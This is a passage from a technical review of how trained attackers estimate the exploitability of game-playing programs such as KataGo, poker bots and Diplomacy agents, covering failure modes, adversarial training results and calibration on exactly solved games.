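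Training a new attacker avoids the hand-written value estimate and the waiting rule. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing poker programs, offers a trained attacker alongside LBR, and *NashPG* uses one for heads-up hold'em. But a trained attacker is still restricted if it must choose its bets from a fixed menu, as ISMCTS-BR did against Slumbot.

The main reason to keep the menu small is computing time. LBR has to query the target about every possible hand for each bet it considers, and Lisý and Bowling needed up to eight hours for 1,000 hands with the largest menu, compared with half an hour when LBR could only fold or call. But LBR can expose most of the same weakness with a few well-chosen bets. Against the program without card abstraction, it won 1849 of the 2403 mbb/h with five bet sizes instead of more than fifty: the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.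 For the program that Kubíček and colleagues trained, whose typical bets started out between a third of the pot and three times the pot, the minimum bet and the bet of eight times the pot would be obvious additions.

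## Why can a trained attacker fail to find a weakness?

A trained attacker doesn't need a hand-written value estimate like LBR's, but it can learn only from its own training games. It will fall short of a best response if it never wins, stops training too early, has an unsuitable network or learning rate, or sticks with the first profitable strategy it finds. These failures can hide a weakness completely. In one Go experiment, an attacker lost most of its games after ordinary training but won most of them after training on a better schedule.

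### When every training game is a loss

An attacker that starts from random play against a strong, fixed target may lose every game, whereas a program that learns by playing against itself wins about half of its games from the start because its opponent is equally bad.

The formulas for ISMCTS-BR imply that an attacker that loses every game can stop learning altogether. The value network learns to predict the result $z$, so if $z=-1$ in every game, it soon predicts −1 everywhere and makes no errors. Every action then has the same average result $Q(a)$, and the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's prior guesses $P(a)$. The policy network trains to match those visit shares, which already match its own output, so nothing pushes the attacker towards better play except the random noise that such programs add to encourage exploration.

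Chance may not supply the first win either. Suppose an exploit needs six exact moves in a row, the attacker has ten choices each time, and any mistake loses the game. A random player finds the sequence once in a million games. The probability that 100,000 random games all miss it is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90.$$

| Exact moves needed | Chance that 100,000 random games all miss | Random games for a 50% chance of one win |
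|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 0.01% | 6,900 |
| 5 | 37% | 69,000 |
| 6 | 90% | 690,000 |
| 7 | 99% | 6.9 million |
| 8 | 99.9% | 69 million |

An evaluator with a budget of 100,000 games would almost certainly find the four-move exploit but miss the eight-move one, even if both win every time. After the first win, the network still has to learn from one success among hundreds of thousands of losses.

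The 2020 preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* reports an example of this failure in chess. The attacker played against copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, Go and shogi. It beat a copy that had trained for 50,000 minibatches (small batches of training positions) but not one that had trained for 100,000. The researchers attribute the failure to the attacker having too little success to learn from.

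That explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence of how exploitable the stronger copy was. The attack could have failed because the extra training removed most of the copy's weaknesses, or because it only made them harder to find by chance.

### Starting with a weaker target

The usual remedy is a curriculum, in which the attacker trains first against weak versions of the target and then against stronger ones. In the six-move example, suppose the evaluator has six versions of the target. The first loses to the first correct move, the second to the first two, and so on. If the attacker remembers what it has learned, it only has to find one new move per version. That takes ten random games on average, so it needs about 60 games in total instead of a million.

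Wang and colleagues used a curriculum in their attacks on KataGo for the same reason, since a randomly initialised network almost always loses to a strong one. KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so their attacker could learn something about Go even from lost games.

The 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability* tested a curriculum in Go by attacking two AlphaZero variants. The value network learns to predict the final result in AlphaZero MSE, and learns from an estimate 25 steps ahead in AlphaZero TD25. Both variants searched with 800 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with this many simulations plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

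When trained directly against the 800-simulation programs, the attacker won roughly 20% of its games against MSE and 40% against TD25. On the scale used earlier for KataGo, these are scores of −0.6 and −0.2, so neither attack revealed any weakness. *Approximate Exploitability* treats the difference as evidence that MSE is less exploitable, but two attackers that both lose more games than they win can't establish this, because TD25 may just have been easier to learn against.

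The researchers then trained an attacker against AlphaZero running one simulation per move, and continued training the same network as they raised AlphaZero's simulations to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They report "results around 90%" from this curriculum.

The paper's text doesn't specify which variant or search budget the 90% refers to. Wang and colleagues read the paper's graph as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The direct attacks also faced 800 simulations, so 65% is the safer figure to compare with them. It corresponds to an exploitability of at least 0.3 out of a possible 1. On that reading, the curriculum raised the win rate by 45 percentage points if the target was MSE and by 25 if it was TD25.

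### Was it the training or the opponent model?

In all of these Go runs, the attacker's search predicted AlphaZero's replies from its policy network alone, which is the wrong model because AlphaZero also searches. The curriculum produced a much stronger attacker with the same opponent model, so the whole improvement belongs to the training term in the earlier breakdown of the exploitability gap. An evaluator who saw only the 20% win rate might well have blamed the opponent model and used a lot of computing time to simulate AlphaZero's search.

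A better opponent model, a better search or more training could raise the 65% win rate, though perhaps not to 100%, because AlphaZero may not be exploitable in every game. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the remaining error comes from each source. We also can't conclude that opponent models generally matter less than training, because in the KataGo experiments a wrong model alone lowered one attacker's win rate from 88% to 15%.

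The two kinds of error can also interact during training. The curriculum starts with AlphaZero using one simulation per move. At that budget, AlphaZero plays almost exactly what its policy network suggests, so the attacker's opponent model is nearly correct. The model becomes less accurate as the budget rises. The curriculum may therefore have helped partly because the attacker learned its first exploit while it could still predict AlphaZero's moves well. Testing this would require a second curriculum that kept the search budget at 800 simulations per move and used older, weaker AlphaZero networks.

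It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the order of the opponents. The curriculum had seven stages, and if they added up to more training than the direct run, the extra training would have helped too. The attackers trained for only 100,000 learning steps, compared with 800,000 in the original AlphaZero work. According to the appendix of *Approximate Exploitability*, the researchers used 4,000 specialised chips to generate games for each AlphaZero target and about 128 chips of a newer type for each attacker.

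A strong attack can look ineffective if the attacker has trained too little against the right opponent. After KataGo's developers added positions from the cyclic attack to its training, the attacker won none of 50 games against a new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

A curriculum can also teach the attacker the wrong attack. It works only if learning to exploit the weaker versions helps the attacker exploit the final target. For instance, an early attack on an old KataGo network did not transfer well to later networks. In the six-move example, if the first version of the target lost to a different opening move, the attacker would learn that move and then have to unlearn it.

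### Networks and learning rates

Even when wins are easy to get, an attacker that uses a neural network can win less than an exact best response would. The 2020 preprint compared two attackers in Leduc poker against a target that acts at random. One stored its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each situation, and won 99.6% of what an exact best response would win. The other used a neural network and won 86%.

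A table is the better choice when the game is small enough, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so a correction in one can introduce an error in another, but it can handle games with far too many situations for a table. The 14% shortfall was avoidable even with a network, since ISMCTS-BR, which also uses one, recovered 98% against random play in Leduc in the 2022 version of the paper.

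*Approximate Exploitability* also reports that ISMCTS-BR got only 90% of the maximum score in chess against a target that picks legal moves at random, while in Go it got 100%. Any competent chess player should beat a random mover nearly every time, so the missing 10% is almost certainly due to the attacker. It could have won nine games out of ten and drawn the other, for instance by reaching winning positions and sometimes failing to force checkmate, but the paper doesn't give the breakdown. If an attacker can't reliably beat random play, its failure to beat a strong chess program is weak evidence that the program is robust.

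*Beyond Reasoning* describes its attackers' settings in unusual detail. The attackers target Solly, the Liar's Poker program mentioned earlier, which plays a reduced version of the game. Each player holds three digits from 1 to 3 and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands.

The attackers were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to predict the total reward that will follow each action and then choose the action with the highest prediction. The researchers trained a separate DQN for each seat, with three hidden layers of 64 units, for a million steps. Training stalled unless they used a high learning rate of 0.1. An evaluator who had kept a more usual rate would probably have reported a lower score, which would have made Solly look more robust.

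To check whether the attacker's network was too small, the researchers also trained a DQN with hidden layers four times as large. It did not score higher, so they reasonably concluded that network capacity had not limited the original attacker. But both attackers used the same learning method, so both may have missed the same weaknesses.

One possible reason is that the attacker explores too little. By the end of the schedule, it took a random action 10% of the time. The three-player game has 28 actions: 27 possible bids and a challenge. When all of them are legal, the attacker randomly picks any particular one with probability $0.1/28$, or about 0.36%. It would try a specific pair of actions that it doesn't already favour about once in 78,000 attempts, and a specific sequence of three about once in 22 million. The attacker explored more early in training, and because rounds of Liar's Poker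 are short, Solly may have no weaknesses that take three unusual actions to reach, but we can't find out by giving the attacker a larger network.

The attackers' winnings fell by about three quarters as Solly trained. Every version faced attackers with the same training budget. Some of the fall surely reflects real improvement, since the early version had trained for only 10,000 steps. The rest could come from weaknesses that still exist but have become too hard for an attacker to find in a million steps. The paper describes the attackers as having "an increasingly hard time exploiting Solly", which fits both explanations.

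In the two-player game, training found a weakness that expert opponents had not clearly shown. A DQN attacker won 12 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players won 4, with a standard error of 10, which is consistent with no advantage. The humans played only 100 hands and the attacker played 1,000, so these results don't show that the attacker was better than the humans.

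### Settling for the first exploit

An attacker that has started to win can also get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different one would win more. This can happen because learning usually proceeds by small changes that raise the average result.

For example, suppose plan A always wins 1. Plan B has ten possible follow-ups, of which one wins 5 and the other nine lose 1. An attacker that tries the follow-ups at random will find that plan B earns

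$$\frac{5-9\times1}{10}=-0.4$$

on average. It therefore shifts towards plan A and tries plan B less and less. If it gives up plan B before it has learned which follow-up wins, it will report a weakness of 1 when the true figure is 5. Its training curve will look healthy, with a steady rise and then a plateau.

None of the experiments cited here cleanly measures how much an attacker loses by stopping at the first weakness it finds. The closest case is KataGo, where Wang and colleagues discovered the cyclic attack only after they had blocked the passing trick. The first attacker was already winning 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, so finding another weakness would have gained it almost nothing in that setting. Against KataGo with search, however, the passing trick worked poorly, while the cyclic attack worked well.

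Early luck decides which exploit an attacker finds first, so separate training runs can end with very different scores. This is probably one reason the best of ten attackers in Holeček and Lisý's Goofspiel experiment revealed nearly twice as much weakness as the average one. Training several attackers from different starting weights therefore helps, provided that the evaluator scores the best one on new games.

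### Two attackers in Diplomacy

Training a new attacker for every target takes a lot of compute, so some evaluators build one from networks they already have. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* for the seven-player board game Diplomacy, played without communication. One attacker plays against six copies of the target. All players write down orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously.

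The attacker, called Sampled Best Response, chooses its orders as follows:

1. It draws a number of candidate sets of orders from a policy network.
2. It draws a few samples of what the six opponents might order, using the target's real policy.
3. It plays out each candidate against each sample for one turn and asks a value network how good the resulting position is.
4. It chooses the candidate with the highest average value.

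This attacker can fail at every step. It can only choose orders from among the candidates, its few samples may be unrepresentative, and the value network's estimate for the position after the turn may be wrong.

Anthony and colleagues built two versions of the attacker. The few-shot attacker takes its candidates from a network that imitates human players and its value network from an unrelated training run, so it learns about the target only through the samples. The best-found attacker draws half of its candidates from the target's own policy and uses the target's value network. The table shows their results against policies from three training methods. In IBR, a policy learns to beat its latest version. In FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, which are forms of fictitious play, it learns to beat a mixture of its past versions. The figures are lower bounds on exploitability, where a win counts as 1.

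| Target | Few-shot, 1 sample | Few-shot, 4 samples | Best-found, 1 sample | Best-found, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.341 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.107 | 0.262 | 0.177 | 0.364 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.021 | 0.140 | 0.223 | 0.411 |

With a single sample, the few-shot attacker found no detectable weakness in the IBR policy. With four samples, its result rose to 0.129, and the best-found attacker reached 0.341. The margins of error are between 0.009 and 0.023. Even the highest figures may be far below the true values, because both attackers plan only one turn ahead.

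Which policy looks weakest also depends on the attacker. With four samples, the few-shot attacker did best against FPPI-1 and the best-found attacker did best against FPPI-2. The differences are larger than the margins of error, so noise probably doesn't explain them. But the best-found attacker changes both the candidates and the value network, so the experiment doesn't show which change exposed the extra weakness in FPPI-2.

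The value network clearly mattered when Anthony and colleagues attacked the policy that imitates human players. One trained on the human games led to weak exploits, so they replaced it with one from a reinforcement learning run. They still suspect that the replacement was less accurate for this target than the value networks they used for the other targets. If so, their comparison makes the imitation policy look more robust than it is.

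### Is difficulty worth measuring?

A weakness that is hard for a trained attacker to find may also be hard for a real opponent to find. *Approximate Exploitability* therefore argues that training an attacker gives evaluators useful information beyond its final score. The paper compares two Leduc poker policies with nearly the same exploitability. One always folds and has an exploitability of exactly 1. The other comes from seven iterations of CFR+, an algorithm that approaches perfect play, and has an exploitability of 1.01. The trained attacker, ISMCTS-BR, took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ policy, which makes more complicated mistakes than folding every hand.

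The difficulty of exploiting a program matters in practice because real opponents have limited time and computing power. Wang and colleagues judge an attacker mainly by its win rate and the compute needed to train and run it. After KataGo's developers trained it on cyclic positions, the researchers could still beat it, but they needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate. They think much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take more compute than is practical. That would be a real gain for someone deciding whether to deploy a program, even if its exploitability hadn't changed.

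Anthony and colleagues had a similar reason for building the few-shot attacker. People could beat earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games, so resisting an attacker that has little information about the program is some progress. During training, their policies became less exploitable by the few-shot attacker, but the strongest exploit found stayed about as strong. Against the final policies, the strongest attackers won 48% of their games, compared with the one in seven (14%) that a seventh copy of the target would average. Training had mostly made the policies' weaknesses harder to find, but an evaluator with only the few-shot results would have concluded that it was making the policies more robust.

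However, how hard a weakness is to find always depends on the method of attack. A random player needs a million games on average to find the six-move exploit, but someone who can work out the sequence by inspecting the program needs only one. An attacker can also train slowly because of a bad learning rate rather than because of the target, so comparing how hard two policies are to exploit requires at least the same attacker with the same settings, and preferably several kinds of attacker.

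A policy can also be hard to exploit for reasons unrelated to skill. Anthony and colleagues describe Diplomacy players who all follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it. The few-shot attacker would fail to exploit six such players, although they might be weak in every other respect.

An exploit that takes a lot of compute to find can still be easy to reuse. The cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, but a Go expert could then use its strategy unaided.

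## Can the error make the weaker of two policies look safer?

Evaluators often estimate exploitability to choose between policies, for instance to decide which version of a program to release. The weaker policy can look safer, because a search may find very little of its weakness and most of the stronger policy's.

### Two lower bounds do not make a ranking

Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the exploitability that the search reveals in policies A and B, and $G_A$ and $G_B$ the exploitability gaps. The true difference between the policies is

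$$\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B=(L_A-L_B)+(G_A-G_B).$$

The evaluator sees only the first bracket. If A's estimate is 0.1 lower than B's, A is actually safer unless its gap exceeds B's by 0.1 or more.

Suppose an attacker can win 0.6 per game against policy A by setting a trap that takes six exact moves. Policy B makes a small mistake at the start of every game, worth 0.3 to the attacker. Without these exploits, the attacker breaks even against both policies. As in the earlier example, it has ten choices per move and starts with 100,000 random games. It will find B's mistake almost at once, but it has a 90% chance of never setting A's trap. If it never does, the evaluator will report 0 for A and 0.3 for B, and choose A even though A is twice as exploitable.

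This evaluator used the same attacker and budget for both policies, but that doesn't make the gaps equal. A policy that searches is harder to model than one that plays straight from its network. It is also slower to query, so the same compute produces fewer training games. When Tseng and colleagues attacked a hardened version of KataGo, raising the visits per move from 256 to 1,024 took slightly more than four times the compute, largely because the training games required more of it. The same doubt applies to the two AlphaZero variants discussed earlier, since one may simply have been easier to learn against.

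Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, study attackers that slightly falsify what a simulated robot observes, rather than opponents in a game, but their results directly test whether the same attackers can be used to evaluate several policies. They trained six defended policies and attacked each with 432 settings of one attack method. The settings that did the most damage to one policy were mostly not the most damaging to another. An evaluator who tunes an attacker on one policy and reuses it on the next will therefore tend to overestimate the second policy's robustness.

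The choice of attack method can also change which of two policies looks more robust. The table shows the lowest reward each attack method achieved against a simulated two-legged walker trained with each of two defences, so a higher number indicates a more robust policy.

| Attack method | Attackers per program | PA-ATLA defence | Advis defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | 432 | 1624 | 3190 |
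| SA-RL | 600 | 4701 | 2155 |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 3737 | 3620 |
| Worst of the three | 2,328 | 1624 | 2155 |

Against 600 SA-RL attackers alone, PA-ATLA looks more than twice as robust as Advis. With all three methods combined, Advis looks more robust. This order is also uncertain, because every entry has a standard deviation above 1,000 and Advis is the researchers' own method. But hundreds of attackers of one kind can clearly miss weaknesses that another kind finds.

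### Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate

Choosing among many policies adds a selection effect. Suppose ten policies all have a true exploitability of 0.5, and for each one the search finds a random share of it, with every value between 40% and 100% equally likely. The estimates then range from 0.2 to 0.5 and average 0.35. The lowest of $n$ such draws lies, on average, $1/(n+1)$ of the way up the range, so the policy that looks safest will show about

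$$0.5\times\Big(0.4+\frac{0.6}{11}\Big)\approx0.23.$$

| Policies compared | Average estimate for the one chosen | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The evaluator who compares ten policies reports less than half of the chosen policy's weakness, and that policy is no safer than the other nine.

This bias makes an estimate too low, whereas choosing the best of several attackers makes it too high. It is also harder to remove. Playing more games doesn't help, because each attacker's score may already be accurate and the bias comes from some of the attackers being poor. If the low share was bad luck, repeating the search on the chosen policy with the same method would bring the estimate back to 0.35 on average. If the share was low because that policy is hard to model, the repeated search will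 return about 0.23 again.

Training several attackers per policy reduces the bias when luck is the cause. If we trained three independent attackers against each policy and used the highest of their scores as the estimate, the estimate for the chosen policy would be about 0.32.

When the policies differ in exploitability, choosing the one with the lowest estimate can mean choosing a worse one. If one policy has an exploitability of 0.4 and another has 0.6, and the random shares are the same as before, the weaker policy gets the lower estimate about 15% of the time.

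This effect can occur in published comparisons. Andam and colleagues chose each defence's training settings based on its results against their full set of attackers, then reported its results against the same attackers. Some of the robustness they report for every defence, including their own, may come from choosing the settings this way.

### Training against an imperfect attacker

Training can do more harm than selecting between existing policies, because it changes the policy to lower its estimated exploitability. The estimate can fall because the policy becomes harder to exploit or because its weakness moves to where the attacker doesn't search, and the training signal is the same in both cases.

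Suppose the search for an attacker against the rock-heavy target (rock 0.5, paper 0.25, scissors 0.25) tries rock and scissors but never paper. The policy that does best against this search plays rock two thirds of the time, paper one third and scissors never.

| Target | Rock wins | Scissors wins | Paper wins (never tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| After training | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

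True exploitability has risen from 0.25 to 0.67, but the change looks like progress because the best score the search can find has dropped from 0 to −0.33.

In practice the attacker usually learns too, and the question is whether it keeps up. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, propose two training methods that minimise an estimated exploitability directly. The quantity they minimise is

$$\hat\Phi(x)=\sum_i\big[u_i(\hat y_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big],$$

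where $x$ holds all the players' strategies and $\hat y_i$ is a learned response for player $i$. With perfect responses this would be NashConv, which they call exploitability. The strategies change to lower $\hat\Phi$ while the responses change to raise it.

A single learned response tends to lag behind changes in the opponent's strategy. Suppose player 1 chooses a number $x$, player 2 chooses $y$, and player 1 wins $xy$. Player 2's best reply flips between very negative and very positive whenever $x$ changes sign. Player 2 then has to relearn its reply, and ordinary training cycles. One version of ApproxED avoids this with a network that takes the current strategies as input and returns a response for each player, so it can retain earlier responses. The other version keeps ten candidate responses per player and trains the strategies against whichever does best. The better candidates get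 more weight in learning, but all of them keep learning, because otherwise a single candidate could dominate and the rest would never improve.

Martin and Sandholm ran each experiment 64 times and compared their methods with earlier ones that can also handle continuous choices. Their methods converged fastest in several small games, including a miniature poker game called Kuhn poker. In two games, one of them a three-player version of matching pennies, theirs converged while all the others diverged. They also trained image generators and judged them by how closely the generated data resembled real data.

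These experiments show that the methods can reach an equilibrium when good responses are easy to learn, but they don't test what happens when the responses miss a weakness. The poker games have at most 32 numbers to learn per player, which is too few for a hidden six-move trap, and the generator experiments don't measure exploitability. The main text doesn't explain how the researchers scored strategies in their security game, in which a defender tries to guard the spot that an attacker picks. To test robustness in a large game, an evaluator would have to freeze the finished policy and train new attackers that weren't used in its training.

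The theory has a similar limit. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in the preprint of *ApproxED*, show that training converges to an equilibrium if exploitability is a convex function of the strategies and the step sizes and gaps meet certain conditions. With $\nu_t$ for the size of training step $t$ and $G_t$ for the gap at that step, the main ones are

$$\sum_t\nu_t=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t\nu_t\,G_t<\infty.$$

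If the gap stayed above some fixed amount, however small, the second sum would be infinite too. The guarantee therefore assumes, without a general proof, that the responses eventually find nearly all of the weakness, at least most of the time.

### KataGo's defences and the attacks that followed

The best evidence on this question from a large game comes from KataGo, because researchers kept attacking it after each defence. The attackers below all model KataGo using only its network, without search, as described earlier.

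Wang and colleagues blocked the pass attacker's trick with a rule that KataGo may pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie in territory it can't lose. The attacker, which had won nearly every game against KataGo playing without search, then lost all 1,000 of its games against the defended program. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the defended program won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the rule had reduced exploitability from nearly the maximum to zero.

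The team then ran the same attack algorithm against KataGo with the defensive rule and got the cyclic attacker, which won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. It also won all 1,000 games against KataGo without the rule, so this second weakness existed before the rule was added. Without search, KataGo's exploitability was close to its maximum of 1 both with and without the rule.

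In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play training games from cyclic positions. The cyclic attacker then won none of 50 games at 32 visits, but after fine-tuning it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the hardened network, released in May 2023, had beaten the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games even without search. At 100,000 visits, the fine-tuned attacker won 17.5% of 40 games. A win rate of 47% gives no positive lower bound on exploitability, but the attacker still won by capturing circular groups, so the training had not removed the weakness.

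Tseng and colleagues then trained two attackers against a KataGo network from December 2023. One used a cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other found a new "gift attack", which KataGo's training on cyclic positions did not protect against. In this attack, KataGo needlessly sacrifices two stones in a sequence that relies on recapturing one. The rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's dead stones comes back to life. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse against longer searches.

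The developer added positions from both attackers to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

They also tried two defences of their own. In one, KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the target's search budget in brackets.

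| Defence | An earlier attacker | A new or retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% (no search) | 100% (no search) |
| Cyclic positions, May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| More positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) |
| Nine rounds of training | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

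In all five rows, the earlier attacker would have made the defended program look safe. The low figures are also less impressive than they look, because in three of the rows the new attacker did far better against a much longer search.

The nine rounds of training probably also produced a real ranking error. Each new version of KataGo had its own attacker trained against it, and the attackers for versions 5, 6 and 8 performed poorly. An evaluator who scored each version by its own attacker would have ranked these three above version 9. But the attacker trained against version 9 beat every version, even when the KataGo versions searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the three versions were no more robust than version 9 and that their attackers got stuck during training. They allow that the three may have been harder to learn to attack, and they think version 9 was probably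 the most robust.

As of the May 2024 network, none of these defences had held against a new attacker. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the follow-up work, concludes in *Beyond the Board* that attacks on the December 2023 network had become harder but its defences were "still incomplete". The KataGo project also began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because their modified software would have needed extra work to run them.

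### Has attacking KataGo become more expensive?

Defenders of adversarial training can reply, as in the previous section, that making attacks much harder is a real gain even if the weakness remains.

The later compute figures only partly support the reply. A GPU-day here is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100, and the win rates are at 4,096 visits.

| KataGo network | Extra GPU-days for this attack | Total for the attacker | Total as a share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
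|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |

Someone starting from scratch would have needed about 65% more compute to attack the May 2024 network than the undefended one, and would have won less often. That is a real but modest gain. For anyone who already had the May 2023 attacker, the extra compute needed for a successful attack had fallen to 293 GPU-days. The total also didn't grow relative to the compute used to train KataGo. If adversarial training were on course to make attacks impractical, the extra compute should have been rising. The comparison isn't controlled, since the attack settings improved over time and KataGo's network design changed.

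Estimates of the compute needed for an attack are subject to the same error as estimates of exploitability. Tseng and colleagues define a policy's robustness to training compute as the smallest amount of compute that can produce an attacker with a given win rate. An attack that researchers find shows only that this minimum is no higher than the amount they used, so an attack that uses more compute than necessary makes the policy look more robust than it is.

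The December 2023 network looked more robust than it was when tested with the attacker trained specifically against it. That attacker took 1,098 extra GPU-days to train and won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained against the May 2024 network from the same starting point, took 293 extra GPU-days and won 35% of games against the December network at the same number of visits. The dedicated attack had therefore overstated the extra compute needed to reach 27% by a factor of almost four. Tseng and colleagues suspect that its training schedule was too long and that it had settled on a narrow form of the cyclic attack.

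Comparing the total compute used to train each attacker can exaggerate how much harder the passing rule made KataGo to attack. The pass attacker took 20 GPU-days to train. An early version of the cyclic attacker could already beat the network without search after 164 GPU-days, about eight times as many. The full cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, over a hundred times as many as the pass attacker, but most of them were used to learn to beat KataGo when it searches, which the pass attacker could barely do.

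The strongest evidence for the reply is the version of KataGo that went through nine rounds of training. Two attackers that had not taken part in those rounds won 81% and 91% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The attacker that won at 4,096 visits had used 7,337 GPU-days in total, more than three times as much as the original cyclic attacker. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, so patching a known attack took about one eighteenth as much compute as finding the next one.

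However, the defence seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended network from June 2022 won 66% of its games against the hardened version. On the scale used earlier, this gives a lower bound on exploitability of 0.32, while the best purpose-built attacker won 59% of its games, which gives 0.18. An evaluator who tested the hardened version only with specialised attackers would have missed that the most effective attacker available was an older copy of KataGo playing normally.

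## How can an evaluator tell that the estimate is too low?

In a large game, an evaluator can't compare the estimate with the true exploitability, but can check whether the attacker behaves as a best response would, first on problems with known answers and then on the target itself. Some failures prove that the estimate is too low, and by how much. Passing every check doesn't prove that the estimate is right, because the attackers haven't tried most legal policies.

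### Calibrating the attacker on solved games

An evaluator can start by running the same attack in a game small enough for an exact calculation, then dividing the attacker's gain by the gain of a best response. For years, such games were very small. Leduc poker has 936 information states, and the largest game in Rudolph and colleagues' list of earlier exact results has 24,576. They released code that does the exact calculation for five much larger games.

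In this version of Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players bid on the combined roll. The other four games are tic-tac-toe and Hex on a 3×3 board, each under two sets of rules and played without seeing the opponent's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another one under the classical rules and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

| Game | Game states | Information states | Value for first player | Seconds per best-response calculation |
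|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 |

These times come from a 24-core machine. Elsewhere the paper gives times of roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the machine and the game. OpenSpiel, the standard research library, ran out of memory on all five games with 256 GB available.

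The new code saves memory by storing each policy as a list of probabilities, one for each sequence of the player's own actions. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists, player 1's average payoff is $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs weighted by chance. With the target's list $y$ fixed, the product $Ay$ gives the value of every sequence the attacker could play. The usual backward pass then finds the best response. The code computes the entries of $A$ as needed and never stores the whole matrix.

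The same formula gives the exact average score of any attacker whose policy the evaluator can write out in full, so calibrating a neural network this way involves no sampling error. But calibrating an attacker that searches before every move would take millions of searches.

Dark Hex allows an even simpler test. The first player has a strategy that always wins, so an attacker that plays first and loses even one game is not a best response to any target.

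Rudolph and colleagues don't compare learned estimates with exact ones. An appendix gives learned estimates of about 0.14 for a policy in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 for one in Abrupt Dark Hex, close to the 0.15 and 0.20 in an earlier paper that used the same training method. The match suggests they reproduced the method correctly, but the estimates would also match if both papers' attackers were equally weak. The comparison would be easy to run with their code, which Holeček and Lisý have already used to compute exact values for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

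The published comparisons mostly involve very weak targets. The table shows, for both versions of *Approximate Exploitability*, what share of the exact value the neural-network attackers found.

| Game | Target | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Plays at random | 86% | 98% |
| Limit hold'em | Always calls | 69% | 97% |
| Limit hold'em | Plays at random | 99% | 90% |

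The 2020 attacker missed almost a third of the weakness of a hold'em player who always calls, but an evaluator who had calibrated it only on the random player would have thought it nearly perfect. Because the recovery rate varies this much between players, dividing an estimate by an average rate is not a sound correction. The attacker also found 93% and 97% of the weakness of two trained policies, in Leduc and Liar's Dice, but both policies were slightly more exploitable than random play.

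An evaluator can easily make stronger calibration targets with the solvers that Rudolph and colleagues include. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, exploitability after 512 iterations is 0.287 with fictitious play, 0.016 with counterfactual regret minimisation, and 0.0004 with a variant that discounts early iterations. If an attacker finds most of the weakness in the fictitious play policy but none in the counterfactual regret minimisation policy, it isn't suitable for testing strong programs.

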